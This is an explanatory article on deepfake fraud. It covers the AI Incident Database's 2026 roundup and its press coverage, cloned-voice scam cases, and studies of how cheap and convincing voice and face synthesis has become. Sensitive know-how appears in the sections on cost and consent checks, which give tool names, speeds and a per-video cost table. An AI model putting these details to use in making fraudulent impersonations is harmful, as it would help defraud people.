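# The AI Incident Database's 2026 finding that deepfake fraud has reached industrial scale

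## What the AI Incident Database reported in February 2026

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In deepfake fraud, criminals use deepfakes to obtain money, usually by impersonating someone the victim has reason to trust, such as a head of government, a newsreader, a doctor, an employer or a relative.

On 2 February 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of harms involving AI, published *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), in which its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, Aisha Down described his analysis in The Guardian as a study that had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. She added cases, a loss figure and expert comment that were not in Atherton's article. Other outlets soon conflated the two articles, which should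 be kept separate because they rest on different evidence.

A few technical terms recur in both. Voice cloning uses a recorded sample of a person's voice to produce new speech in that voice. A face swap replaces the face in a video or live call with another person's, so an impostor can appear on a webcam as somebody else. A lip-sync video alters the mouth movements in real footage to match new speech. Lip-sync suits advertisements because the speaker doesn't have to respond to viewers, but a fraudster who wants to hold a conversation on camera as someone else needs a technique that works live, such as a face swap.

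### The archive and its entries

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, launched the AIID in 2020 on the model of aviation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) attributes much of the safety of air travel to a shared record of accidents and near misses. AI developers had no such record and kept repeating one another's mistakes. McGregor also borrowed the practice in computer security of giving each known flaw a fixed public number, so that people discussing a case can be sure they mean the same one. He intended the database to tell people "what can go wrong" when someone deploys a given system. He also hoped researchers would use it to track the rate of incidents over time, which is much harder because the collection consists largely of press reports.

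The Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profit groups, originally housed the project. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to advance the database, now runs it, with McGregor as executive director. Anyone may submit a case, and people are invited to do so "when in doubt", but most of the archive's growth has come from one person, Atherton, whom the database's table of contributors credits with 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters come next, with 156 between them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the collection at over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Incident numbers had passed 1,350 by the end of January 2026 and had reached 1,828 by mid-November.

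*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) briefly defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." "Event" means that something has to have happened, so a warning that criminals could clone voices does not qualify. "Alleged" means that the editors do not rule on whether the story is true, which is why the titles of entries so often include "reportedly" and "purportedly".

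In October, eight months after the finding on fraud, Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the tests in more detail in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An AI system is implicated if the harm would probably not have occurred in much the same way without it, though the system need not be the main cause. Near harm covers cases where something outside the system stopped the damage, such as a bank employee stepping in when a victim is about to send money after a voice-cloning call. For scams, an incident may begin once someone uses the fake against a target, even if nobody has paid.

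In the AI Incident Database, a report is a document, such as a newspaper story, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An incident ID is a numbered entry where the editors group every report of the same event, along with a title, a date and their own short summary. One ID may therefore cover a single report or dozens.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1261* concerns a pop-up advertisement on YouTube that a member of the public reported to Western Australia's consumer watchdog in November 2025. In it, a deepfake of the state's premier, Roger Cook, claimed that people who put in $400 were making around $19,200 in their first month. The entry cites one report, ABC's *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025), which names no one who had lost money. The database's editors listed Cook among the harmed, along with Australian investors, the general public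 and "epistemic integrity", their term for people's ability to know what is true.

The entry's summary also contains a minor error. It says the advertisement reportedly used less than ten seconds of real footage and voice. But Trish Blake, the state's consumer protection commissioner, told ABC that fraudsters need no more than a ten-second recording of someone to make a deepfake. She was talking about the technology in general and gave no figure for the Cook video. The mistake is a reason to read the underlying report as well as the entry.

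Incident 1236, at the other end of the range, covers "Quantum AI", a family of fake investment schemes that goes back to about 2020. The AI Incident Database's *Consumers* index lists 28 reports for it. Some of its offshoots also have their own incident numbers. In the *AI Incident Roundup* he wrote in November 2025, Atherton described incident 1207, a fake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, as part of the same family. A tally of incident IDs therefore counts editorial entries and cannot be converted into a number of scams, videos or victims.

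### Atherton's roundup

About every three months, Atherton writes a roundup of the entries added since the last one. The roundup of 2 February covered 108 new IDs, 1254 to 1361, that the editors added between the beginning of November 2025 and the end of January 2026. Many of the events were older. A fake of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest dated from January 2024, an Ottawa couple lost CA$177,023 to a fake Elon Musk in October 2023, and one election video was from 2020.

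Some of the 108 incidents involved neither deepfakes nor fraud, such as robotaxis that passed stopped school buses and a court ruling that a judge had allegedly drafted with ChatGPT. Another large group concerned sexual images of schoolchildren. Nawrocki (2026), in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, mistakenly described the total as "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents". Atherton gave no total for fraud. He cited 19 incident IDs under that heading, one of which was about Meta's advertising system rather than a particular fake. Other incidents on the list clearly belong there too, including those of a British widow who reportedly lost $600,000 to someone impersonating Jason Momoa and a play school owner in Indore, India, who lost about $1,080 to a voice-cloning scam.

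Atherton called "impersonation-for-profit", the use of a trusted person's faked likeness to obtain money, the "largest, most repetitive thread" in the batch. The repetition seems to have struck him more than the size. In the typical case, a video on a large social network appears to show a politician, broadcaster, celebrity or business leader endorsing a product or an investment platform. People who respond are led through a series of pages and messages that ends in a transfer of money. Atherton found the pattern in Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece, Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus, usually with local figures, and in many entries involving a faked Elon Musk. A variant used fake doctors to sell wellness products. One of the entries, number 1256, concerns 5,000 Swedish investors and 500 million kronor, but the list counts it as a single entry, like the one about the play school in Indore.

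Atherton drew an argument from the repetition about how the business works. A fake only has to be plausible for as long as it takes someone to go from noticing a video to acting on it. That is a much lower bar than surviving inspection, which is what people have in mind when they ask whether a deepfake is "convincing". Because fakes cost little, fraudsters can make many versions, watch which ones draw clicks and messages, and adjust the next batch. They then find their audience with the targeting tools that platforms sell to every advertiser. Atherton called the videos the front end of an "industrial fraud stack". In software, a stack is a set of layers that each depend on the one below. Here the layers would be the fake, the advertising system that delivers it, the people or programs that handle replies, and the channel for the money. He later summarized this as "cheap realism + distribution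 + weak verification".

The account is persuasive as a description of the cases but weaker as evidence. Atherton wrote that fakes are cheap without giving a price, and that fraudsters adjust them according to what draws responses without giving an example. The entry on Meta supports the part about advertising, but most of the other entries record the video and the loss and little about what happened in between.

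He also wrote that the thread was consistent with earlier roundups, and he did not present any of it as a discovery. In the November 2025 roundup, which he revised in March 2026, he had written that the surprise, "if there is one", was how ordinary such fraud had become.

### The Guardian's article

Down called the finding a study in his article of 6 February, which brought it to a far larger public. Atherton had summarised a quarter's additions to an archive, whereas a study of deepfake fraud would normally start from a question, fix in advance which cases to collect, and compare them with an earlier period or other kinds of fraud. In the *AI Incident Roundup* that followed in May 2026, Atherton referred to his February text as "an analysis" that Down had taken up, which seems about right.

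Her article also included a payment made in Singapore after a video call with fake executives, and a job candidate whose face on screen was not real. Neither is among the 108 new entries. She gave an estimate of £9.4 billion for British fraud losses, which is not an AIID figure. She also repeated the case of the Western Australian premier, Roger Cook, but called him Robert.

Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT, calculated that fraud and scams had been the largest group of reported incidents in 11 of the past 12 months. This figure did not come from Atherton's roundup. Mylius also told Time that trends across the whole archive are very hard to see because it mixes very different technologies without a comprehensive structure. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate project, tries to supply some of that structure by using language models to sort the AIID's reports by type of risk and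 severity.

Fred Heiding, who researches AI and cybersecurity at Harvard, said AI models were getting better and cheaper and that "almost anyone can use them now". He thought voice cloning was already good enough for fraudsters but video was not yet, and that the worst was still to come.

Within days, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) attributed the whole finding to "a study by the AI Incident Database" and described the £9.4 billion as losses from "AI fraud", though Down had given it as a figure for fraud, not AI fraud specifically. Nobody had measured a ten-figure loss to deepfakes in one country, but a reader of the TechCentral.ie article would think an AI research body had.

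### Cheap, easy and large in scale

Apart from the figures they took from other sources, Atherton and Down claimed that deepfake fraud is cheap, easy, and large in scale.

Deepfake fraud costs more than the price of a fake voice or face. Fraudsters also pay for advertisements and for people to answer victims' messages. If the fake is the least expensive part of the operation, a fall in its price may have less effect than one would expect.

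Blake's ten seconds and Heiding's "almost anyone" are both claims about ease, meaning how little skill, time and source material are needed, though the two did not quite agree about video. Blake thought it was already practically impossible to tell a fake from the real thing by eye. But she also said that anyone who could watch the Cook advertisement slowly would see lips out of sync with the words and slightly unusual hands, and that a pop-up gives viewers no chance to do so. If she was right, the pop-up format made up for faults in the fake, and fraud can be easy even before the technology is good.

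Scale is the most ambiguous of the three, because "industrial" has two senses. Atherton mostly used the word to describe organisation, meaning a repeatable process whose layers fit together and whose output is adjusted according to results. "Industrial scale", the phrase that spread, describes volume, meaning how many people lose how much. A highly organised trade may still be small compared with older kinds of fraud, and many people may lose money to crude fakes made by unconnected amateurs. "Default business model" is a stronger claim than either, since it implies that fraudsters now ordinarily fake a trusted person. The AIID includes only cases in which AI played a part, so its entries cannot show what share of all fraud uses deepfakes. That figure has to come from banks, police forces and consumer agencies, which also count frauds that don't involve AI.

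## Cloned voices on the telephone, from 2019

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the firm's German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within the hour, and he did. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) made the case public. Several officials told the newspaper they had not heard of an earlier crime that so clearly involved AI.

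The impostor rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time, from an Austrian number, to ask for another payment. The reimbursement hadn't arrived, so the executive phoned his real boss. According to a Washington Post report that the NZ Herald reprinted, the impostor rang while the two men were still talking and demanded to speak to the executive. The €220,000 went through accounts in Hungary and Mexico and disappeared.

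The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that the voice was artificial. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, relied on the executive's recollection. The executive had spoken directly with his boss several times before, and had recognised the slight German accent and the melody of his speech. Kirsch also tried a commercial voice-cloning product on himself and thought the copy sounded real. His test made cloning a plausible explanation in 2019, but it could not show that anyone had used it on this call. Nobody had recorded the call, the insurer didn't know which software was involved, and the police investigation ended without a suspect.

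A good mimic could also have fooled the energy executive. The French-Israeli fraudster Gilbert Chikli had already been convicted of a "CEO phone scam" in which he tricked people into sending company funds to various accounts, according to Sitbon (2020). In March 2020 a Paris court sentenced him to 11 years for leading a scheme whose members posed as the minister Jean-Yves Le Drian, according to DW's *France* (2020). Neither scheme needed a cloned voice. The energy executive knew the voice he expected to hear, which would have made a mimic's job harder, but he paid even though he found the request "rather strange", according to the South China Morning Post's copy of the Washington Post report. Cloning is a reasonable guess, but the case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

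A much larger case followed on 15 January 2020. It came to light in 2021, when a Forbes journalist found the United Arab Emirates' request to US authorities for evidence. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* reproduces the description of the crime. A company's branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the director and received emails that also seemed to come from him. They told the manager that the company was about to buy another one and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner would handle the purchase. Zelner emailed a letter of authorisation and asked for $35 million, which the manager sent to several accounts. The Emirati authorities counted at least 17 defendants, known and unknown, and traced two transfers totalling about $416,000 to a US bank.

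"Bank theft" is misleading, since the victim was a company. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 147* lists the harmed parties as an unnamed Japanese firm and its branch manager in Hong Kong, though the headline calls him a bank manager. The Emirati authorities said that the defendants had used "deep voice" technology. The authorities may have had better grounds than Kirsch, because they had identified some of the suspects, but their description of the crime doesn't explain how they knew.

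Fortune (2021) reported a smaller case from that February. The finance chief of a pharmaceutical company approved a $200,000 transfer after hearing a voicemail in his chief executive's voice, and an email from the executive's own account confirmed the request. Emails had also backed up the voice in the two earlier cases. A fraudster with access to a boss's email, or a convincing imitation of it, already has much of what is needed to obtain a payment, even without a cloned voice.

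### Calls in a relative's voice

A call from a relative in trouble usually comes without supporting documents, so the fraud depends more on the voice. By 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was warning about calls that imitate a relative's voice. In December 2023 a 25-year-old man in Lucknow, India, sent 44,500 rupees (roughly $530) to a caller who sounded like his uncle, according to OECD's *First AI Voice Deepfake Scam Reported in Lucknow* (2023). Software wrote that summary from press coverage. Such calls bring in far less than $35 million, but the fraudster doesn't need to know who approves a company's payments, and almost everyone has a relative who can be impersonated.

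The AIID has since added several cloned-voice calls. Three of the four discussed here, incidents 1482, 1505 and 1566, appeared in Atherton's August 2026 roundup. The entries help explain how such calls work, but they can't show how common they are.

The fullest account is The Spokesman-Review's *His daughter called him crying*, which covers incident 1482. Mark Young, a 75-year-old retired police officer in Washington state, answered the phone on 23 March 2026 and heard what sounded like his 24-year-old daughter crying. The voice said she had been in an accident and needed help. A man who called himself a medic took over, followed by a man with a Scottish accent who said he was a drug dealer. He told Young that the crash had interrupted a deal, that his daughter had seen something she shouldn't have, and that he was holding her hostage.

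Investigators later suspected that the callers had cloned the voice from a recording, but the family doesn't know which one. Erin West of Operation Shamrock, an anti-scam organisation, told a television station that fraudsters often take recordings from social media or phone calls. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Silent Call Fraud Scheme in Indonesia* (2026) summarises a warning from officials in Tangerang, Indonesia, about silent calls that record whoever answers. Saying "hello?" a few times gives the callers very little speech, but West thought a few seconds were enough to clone a voice.

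Young heard his daughter's faked voice only a few times in 30 hours. The man with the Scottish accent, whom Young took to be a real person, carried out most of the fraud, and he spent much of that time keeping Young from talking to anyone else. He threatened to punish Young's daughter if Young hung up, and made him read out the mile markers when he drove. Young once slipped down to a hotel lobby and rang his wife from the desk, but her phone was off and her voicemail was full.

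The man also had Young withdraw cash and send it in amounts of $2,500 from shops in several towns, at least some of it to Mexico. Young lost $13,000 in total, although the transfers the newspaper describes add up to $12,500. He was trying to withdraw another $17,000 in Pullman when he passed a note to Alex Navarro, the assistant branch manager. Navarro pretended to count out the money, loudly and slowly, while a colleague called the police. An officer then reached Young's wife, who was on the phone with their daughter. The daughter was safe at home in Spokane.

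Two months later Deborah Del Mastro, in Martinez, California, heard nearly the same story (incident 1505). Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, reported that a caller told her a Mexican cartel had kidnapped her daughter, who had seen something she wasn't supposed to. He played a few seconds of a sobbing voice, then cut it off. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He had promised to release her daughter at a grocery store. When her daughter didn't appear, Del Mastro called her and found she was at work. The two stories are so alike that the callers were probably using a common script, much as the makers of investment videos reuse theirs.

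In the two cases from Indore, in central India, the callers posed as relatives asking for money, not as kidnappers. In January 2026 the play school owner of incident 1339 took a call from a number much like her cousin's. The caller said a friend of his needed urgent heart surgery, and sent her QR codes to pay with. NDTV's *Scamsters Use AI To Clone Cousin's Voice, Dupe Indore Teacher* puts her loss at 97,500 rupees, about $1,080, in four payments. Free Press Journal's *Indore Cyber Crime* (2026) reports that a fake text message about money credited to her account helped deceive her. The victim in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1566* (2026) lost 183,000 rupees, about $2,000, to a caller who sounded like his brother-in-law in Sydney and claimed to be facing prison over an expired visa.

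### "Phantom Hacker"

The callers in the "Phantom Hacker" scheme, incident 1280, impersonate institutions instead of relatives. The FBI's *"Phantom Hacker" Scams Target Senior Citizens* described three stages in 2023. Someone posing as technical support persuades the victim to install remote-access software, then finds out which of the victim's accounts holds the most money. A supposed employee of the victim's bank then calls to say that a foreign hacker has broken in and that the money must move to a "safe" account, and tells the victim to keep the reason secret. If the victim has doubts, someone claiming to be from the Federal Reserve or another government agency may get in touch, sometimes with an official-looking letter.

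The FBI's October 2023 warning about the scam did not mention AI. In autumn 2025, news reports began to allege that newer versions of the scam used cloned voices, false caller IDs and realistic digital documents or images. Atherton noted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1280* (2025) that the FBI's earlier advisories had not confirmed any of this, but the entry still carries the date of the 2023 warning.

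WAPT's *FBI warns of new 'Phantom Hacker' scam draining bank accounts* (2025) reported that the scheme had taken over $1 billion. A headline from another outlet, filed under the same entry, attributed that sum to AI deepfakes, but little evidence supports this. Faking a caller ID doesn't require AI, and copying a particular person's voice helps a fraudster little when the victim has never heard the bank employee supposedly calling. The scheme was also growing well before anyone reported AI in it. According to *Phantom Hacker Scams Have Caused Significant Losses for Older Individuals*, the number of older adults who reported losing $10,000 or more rose over fourfold between 2020 and 2024.

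### Proving that a voice was cloned

In the family cases, the evidence for cloning is mostly that the victim recognised the voice. Rajesh Dandotiya, a senior police officer in Indore, said the voice in the school owner's case was exactly like her cousin's, which "strongly indicates" AI. But the school owner hadn't spoken to her cousin for almost two years.

A victim's report of a perfect likeness is also weak evidence that a voice was cloned. People who think the voice sounds wrong tend to hang up, and their calls seldom become cases. Those who pay will nearly always report a perfect likeness, whether the caller used software, was a good mimic or happened to sound similar. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security firm Symantec, told the Washington Post in 2019 that some cloned voices wouldn't fool a calm listener, but that fraudsters got away with them by creating panic and blaming odd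 sounds on a lift or a car. Creating panic would help a human mimic just as much.

Incident 1566 shows how easily a fraud can be attributed to AI. The entry rests on one news report. Free Press Journal's *Indore News* (2025) describes what is almost certainly the same fraud, with the same sum, month and city and a brother-in-law in Australia. But it reports the police as saying only that the two voices were similar, with no mention of AI.

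The American cases are stronger, because parents know their children's voices well. But sobbing disguises a voice, and Del Mastro heard only a short burst. Good Morning America described the use of AI in her case as suspected, while Quigley reported it as fact. Young heard the voice several times and tried to calm the speaker. Cloning was cheap by 2026, so software is a more likely explanation for his call than a gang with a woman who could pass for his daughter. That is a judgement about probabilities, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1482* rightly keeps the word "purportedly".

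A recording would help a good deal, since an analyst could look for traces of synthesis and compare the voice with the relative's own. Fraudsters who leave voicemails, as in the pharmaceutical case, provide such a recording. An article that SecureLogix reposted included a recorded fake, but its writer thought the best clones of the time were much more convincing. A seized computer holding the cloning software and a sample of the relative's speech would be even better evidence, as would a confession that matches the other evidence.

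Arrests can also correct the account of how a scam worked. In Free Press Journal's *Scam Alert! Indore Youth Cheats NRI Of ₹2.68 Crore By Impersonating Woman*, police describe a man who took about $300,000 from someone he had met through a matrimonial site. He had used a voice-changing app, which makes a man sound like a woman without copying a particular person's voice. Under interrogation, he added that a real woman had spoken to the victim on two or three of the calls.

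### Calling back and code words

Police in Indore advise people to verify any urgent request for money, even if the voice is familiar. The simplest way is to call the relative on a known number. The cases support this advice, since contact with the real person exposed the fraud in the 2019 call, both American cases and both Indore cases. But the victim usually made contact only after paying.

Calling back can also fail. The Free Press Journal reported that a petrol pump owner in Khargone, in the same state as Indore, doubted a caller who claimed that federal investigators had arrested his daughter. He rang her, but she didn't answer, which frightened him more, and he paid 50,000 rupees. If the caller has ordered the victim to stay on the line, the victim needs another phone or another person to make the call. NBC Palm Springs (2026), in advice published alongside an FBI warning, mentions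 a separate phone line. It also suggests letting unfamiliar numbers go to voicemail so that callers can't collect a voice sample, though this does little to protect people whose voices are already on social media.

The Youngs and West all recommend a code word that only the family knows. There seems to be no published test of whether families remember to ask for it in a panic, or of how often it stops a payment. Young could have asked for one, since he spoke to the voice more than once. Del Mastro had less chance, because the caller cut the voice off and ordered her not to speak. If a caller refuses to let a relative give the word, that would be a reason to doubt him, but a parent who believes a kidnapper is listening may be too afraid to insist.

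People can follow the Federal Trade Commission's advice on payment without recognising a fake. The agency says a demand for a wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift card numbers may be a sign of fraud, because money sent in these ways is hard to get back. In Madhya Pradesh, the state that includes Indore, residents lost 10.54 billion rupees to cyber fraud of all kinds between May 2021 and July 2025 and got back 0.18% of it.

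## How faking a voice or face became cheap, 2022 to 2026

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the 40-second recording for $150. The software was a small part of that cost, since he used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered voice cloning from $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). Voice cloning has since become free to anyone with a recent phone, and the tools for faking video have also become cheaper.

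### Cloning a voice from one sample

Voice-cloning software first reduces a recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how someone sounds regardless of what they say. A speech generator then combines the embedding with a written text and computes how the text would sound in that voice. A third program, the vocoder, turns the result into audio. *De-AntiFake* (2025) also describes voice conversion, which starts from another person's speech instead of a text and changes the timbre while keeping the words.

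Older systems could only imitate people whose recordings were in the training data. Newer ones train on so many speakers that they can produce a voice they have never processed, given only its embedding. YourTTS, an open system from 2022, worked this way. Its developers could add a training check that computed an embedding of the generated speech, compared it with the real speaker's, and adjusted the generator to narrow the gap, as *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) explains. *De-AntiFake* treats the move to one-sample cloning as the main increase in risk, because an attacker can now use an online service or a downloaded model without expertise.

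Voice cloning already needed only a short sample early in the period. Tortoise, another open model, works from three to ten seconds of sometimes noisy speech, according to *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025). The ten seconds that Trish Blake mentioned in Western Australia was therefore not new by late 2025. The bigger changes were in the languages a cloned voice could speak and the computers needed to produce it. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system that can reproduce a voice in another language without a transcript of the sample. In November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a free model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone, described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026). It represents a speaker with 192 numbers, and they tested it in 35 languages.

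In their test, voice-comparison software gave the clones an average of 81 out of 100 for likeness to the speaker, but gave genuine recordings of the same speaker only 74. The clones probably scored higher because a clone sticks closely to the one sample it comes from, whereas people sound different from one recording to the next. Clark and colleagues also used the same scoring software in the last stage of training, which would raise the clones' scores a little. On recordings from outside the studio, the genuine speech scored slightly higher.

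The model keeps pace with speech, so a caller could use it live, but a person or another program still has to supply the text. The model still has some faults. Clark and colleagues had to train it not to stop early or run on. When they gave it a raw clip instead of an embedding, the likeness fell sharply for recordings made outside a studio.

### Lip-sync, face swaps and single photographs

A lip-sync video needs real footage of the target and a new soundtrack. Wav2Lip, an early system, redrew only the region around the mouth, and its developers trained it with a second program that checked whether lips and sound matched. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) traces the development from Wav2Lip to MuseTalk, which dubs 30 frames a second on a single data-centre chip. That is fast enough for live use, though the picture is only 256 pixels square. The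 typical fault is lips that drift out of time with the words, which Blake pointed out in the Cook advertisement.

The first face-swapping systems needed separate training for every pair of people, the one on camera and the one to be imitated, according to Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*. Later models, including the widely used InSwapper, need only a photograph of the target. Luo and colleagues measured InSwapper at almost 29 frames a second on a gaming graphics card, with a delay of a twentieth of a second. It processes each frame separately, which can make the face flicker. Slower methods built on video generators look steadier, but one of the best produced fewer than two frames a second and lagged by 45 seconds.

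Luo and colleagues' own system, from October 2026, closes much of that gap by generating only the area around the face and using only a few recent frames. It runs at 21 frames a second on the same card and stays stable for ten minutes. But it lags by 1.8 seconds, which is awkward in conversation. Its faces also resemble the target less than InSwapper's, scoring 0.58 against 0.74 on a face-recognition scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a fraudster on a live call might reasonably prefer the older InSwapper.

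The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) suggests that good live tools were still scarce in 2024 and early 2025. It covers 17 face-swap tools discussed or advertised on Telegram, darknet forums and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five offered true live swapping, two had improved handling of poor lighting, and none had built-in voice cloning. The usual faults were flickering edges, colours that jumped when the light changed, and mistimed blinks or lip movements. The assessment relies on the tools' documentation and websites, not tests, so it may overstate what some of them can do.

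In an experiment with six people, *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) found that swapped faces took longer to complete gestures requested as a test, and that covering part of the face gave the most useful sign of a swap. But the extra time was typically about a second, which a person on a video call could easily miss. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes a Microsoft Teams call in May 2026 in which a stranger used a gaming laptop and a program called Haotian AI to appear with the reporter's face. The copy included the reporter's stubble, grin and the bags under his eyes.

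A fake video can be made from a single photograph, without any footage of the target. SadTalker uses the soundtrack to compute how a three-dimensional model of the face should move, while later systems such as EMO and Hallo generate the moving portrait directly from the sound. By 2026 this worked live. In March, *AvatarForcing* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported 34 milliseconds a frame, or about 29 frames a second. In September, Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026) released a system, described in *AVTR-1*, that animates one image in real time on consumer graphics cards. It takes in the speech of both parties, so the face also moves while it appears to listen. A separate voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation, supplies the words, so nobody has to sit in front of a camera.

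That system moves the brows, eyes and mouth and turns the head, but it keeps the head the same size and in the same position as in the photograph, so the figure can't lean towards the camera. Other developers have begun to generate face and voice together. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) reports live video with speech at about 22 frames a second for a minute at a time, though on an H200, an expensive data-centre chip. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that one extra layer and a fairly short period of further training are enough to make such a model speak in a particular person's voice.

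### The cost of a 30-second endorsement

Suppose a fraudster has real footage of a politician and wants a 30-second video in which the politician recommends an investment platform. In 2025, according to the NBC story *AI can steal your voice*, a custom voice clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at four other services. At its reported speed, MuseTalk would take about 30 seconds to match the politician's lips to the speech.

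Generating the footage from scratch takes longer. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, made five-second clips on an H200 with three free video models, which took roughly 3, 12 and 33 minutes per clip. A 30-second video would need six such clips. The table shows the computing cost at $4 an hour, an assumed rental price for the chip. The last column is for 50 versions, ten in each of five languages.

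| | One video | 50 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice, at 2025 prices | $0 to $5 | $0 to $5 |
| Lip-sync on real footage | 30 seconds, $0.03 | 25 minutes, $1.67 |
| Wholly generated footage | 18 minutes to 3.3 hours, $1.20 to $13.20 | 15 to 165 hours, $60 to $660 |

Fifty lip-sync videos therefore cost less than $7 if a month's subscription covers 25 minutes of speech. If it doesn't, a free model can produce the speech. Doubling the assumed chip price would add less than $2. Carpenter's $150 would pay for more than 20 such batches.

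The sum leaves out advertising and labour, such as writing scripts, checking translations and throwing away bad takes. It also makes the footage look easier to generate than it is, because the clips Shykula and colleagues made were silent and six of them would have to join without visible jumps. Still, making 50 videos instead of one adds almost nothing to the lip-sync bill. On price, at least, Atherton was right that fraudsters can afford to try many versions.

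Live face swaps cost more, but there is little evidence of their price. Resemble AI put the price of the face-swap software Haotian AI at "a few hundred dollars", in a statement quoted in Cryptonewz's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Is Becoming a Market Fraud Tool with Deepfakes*. The 404 Media investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* found that Haotian had brought in more than $4 million and was probably built on free face-swap tools. Its customers were mainly paying for technical support, and could have had something similar for free if they had known how to set it up.

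Haotian also has competitors. Over about two years, officials of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) identified more than ten face-swap tools that criminals in Southeast Asia may have been using, according to AI News' *The Ultra Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025). UNODC (2024) had earlier reported that, in the first half of 2024, mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups in the region rose by more than 600% across the online platforms it monitored. Sellers evidently thought there was a market, although mentions don't measure sales and a large percentage increase can start from a small number.

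### Consent checks

Voice-cloning companies could refuse to copy the voice of anyone who hasn't agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six services it reviewed took no basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* reported in March 2025 that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Claburn reported in The Register that users needed only a name and an email address to open an account at Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT or Descript.

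The other two services did somewhat better. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing an old one. Descript required the user to record a set consent statement. NBC Miami called this somewhat effective, since a fraudster would need another service to fake the statement. That is a small obstacle because there are four such services to choose from.

Consumer Reports considered the safeguards of five of the six services easy to bypass, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. The article also reports that ElevenLabs had partnered with Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detectors. A detector may help identify a clone, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one.

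No one seems to have published a repeat of the Consumer Reports test on 2026 versions of these services. The closest equivalent for video comes from Shykula and colleagues, who used four commercial video generators through a paid platform in March 2026. The generators rejected six of roughly 800 requests. But the prompts described unnamed people talking to a camera or an interviewer, and the researchers left out official statements because of the platform's restrictions, so the study did not test the kind of request a fraudster would make.

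Consent checks also apply only on the company's own website. Anyone can download Clark and colleagues' model, or the free video models that Shykula and colleagues used, and run them on a private or rented computer where no company reviews the request. Better checks would still help, because they would stop people who can't or won't run a model themselves.

### Whether people can tell

In the first of two experiments with ElevenLabs clones of 220 speakers, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking, without telling them that some voices were artificial. The typical listener said yes to 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% of pairs from the same real speaker and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. Because the listeners had no warning, the test was closer to a fraudulent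 phone call than most studies are. But they didn't know the speakers, so it remains unclear whether parents would do better with a clone of their own child.

In the second experiment, 300 other people labelled single clips as real or AI-generated. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong asked 1,768 players of an online game the same question, using 138 speech systems. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports 195 people's judgements of video, and Shykula and colleagues showed silent five-second video clips to an estimated 118 students.

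Someone who calls every clip fake will catch every fake, so the share of fakes that people catch means little without the share of real clips they correctly identify as real. The last column of the table below averages the two rates, and guessing would score 50%.

| Study and material | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 64% |
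| Müller and Choong, all speech systems | 71.2% | 64.1% | 68% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 61.3% | 64.1% | 63% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, video | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Shykula and colleagues, new video generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues, LTX 2.3 from a still image | 25.2% | 76.0% | 51% |

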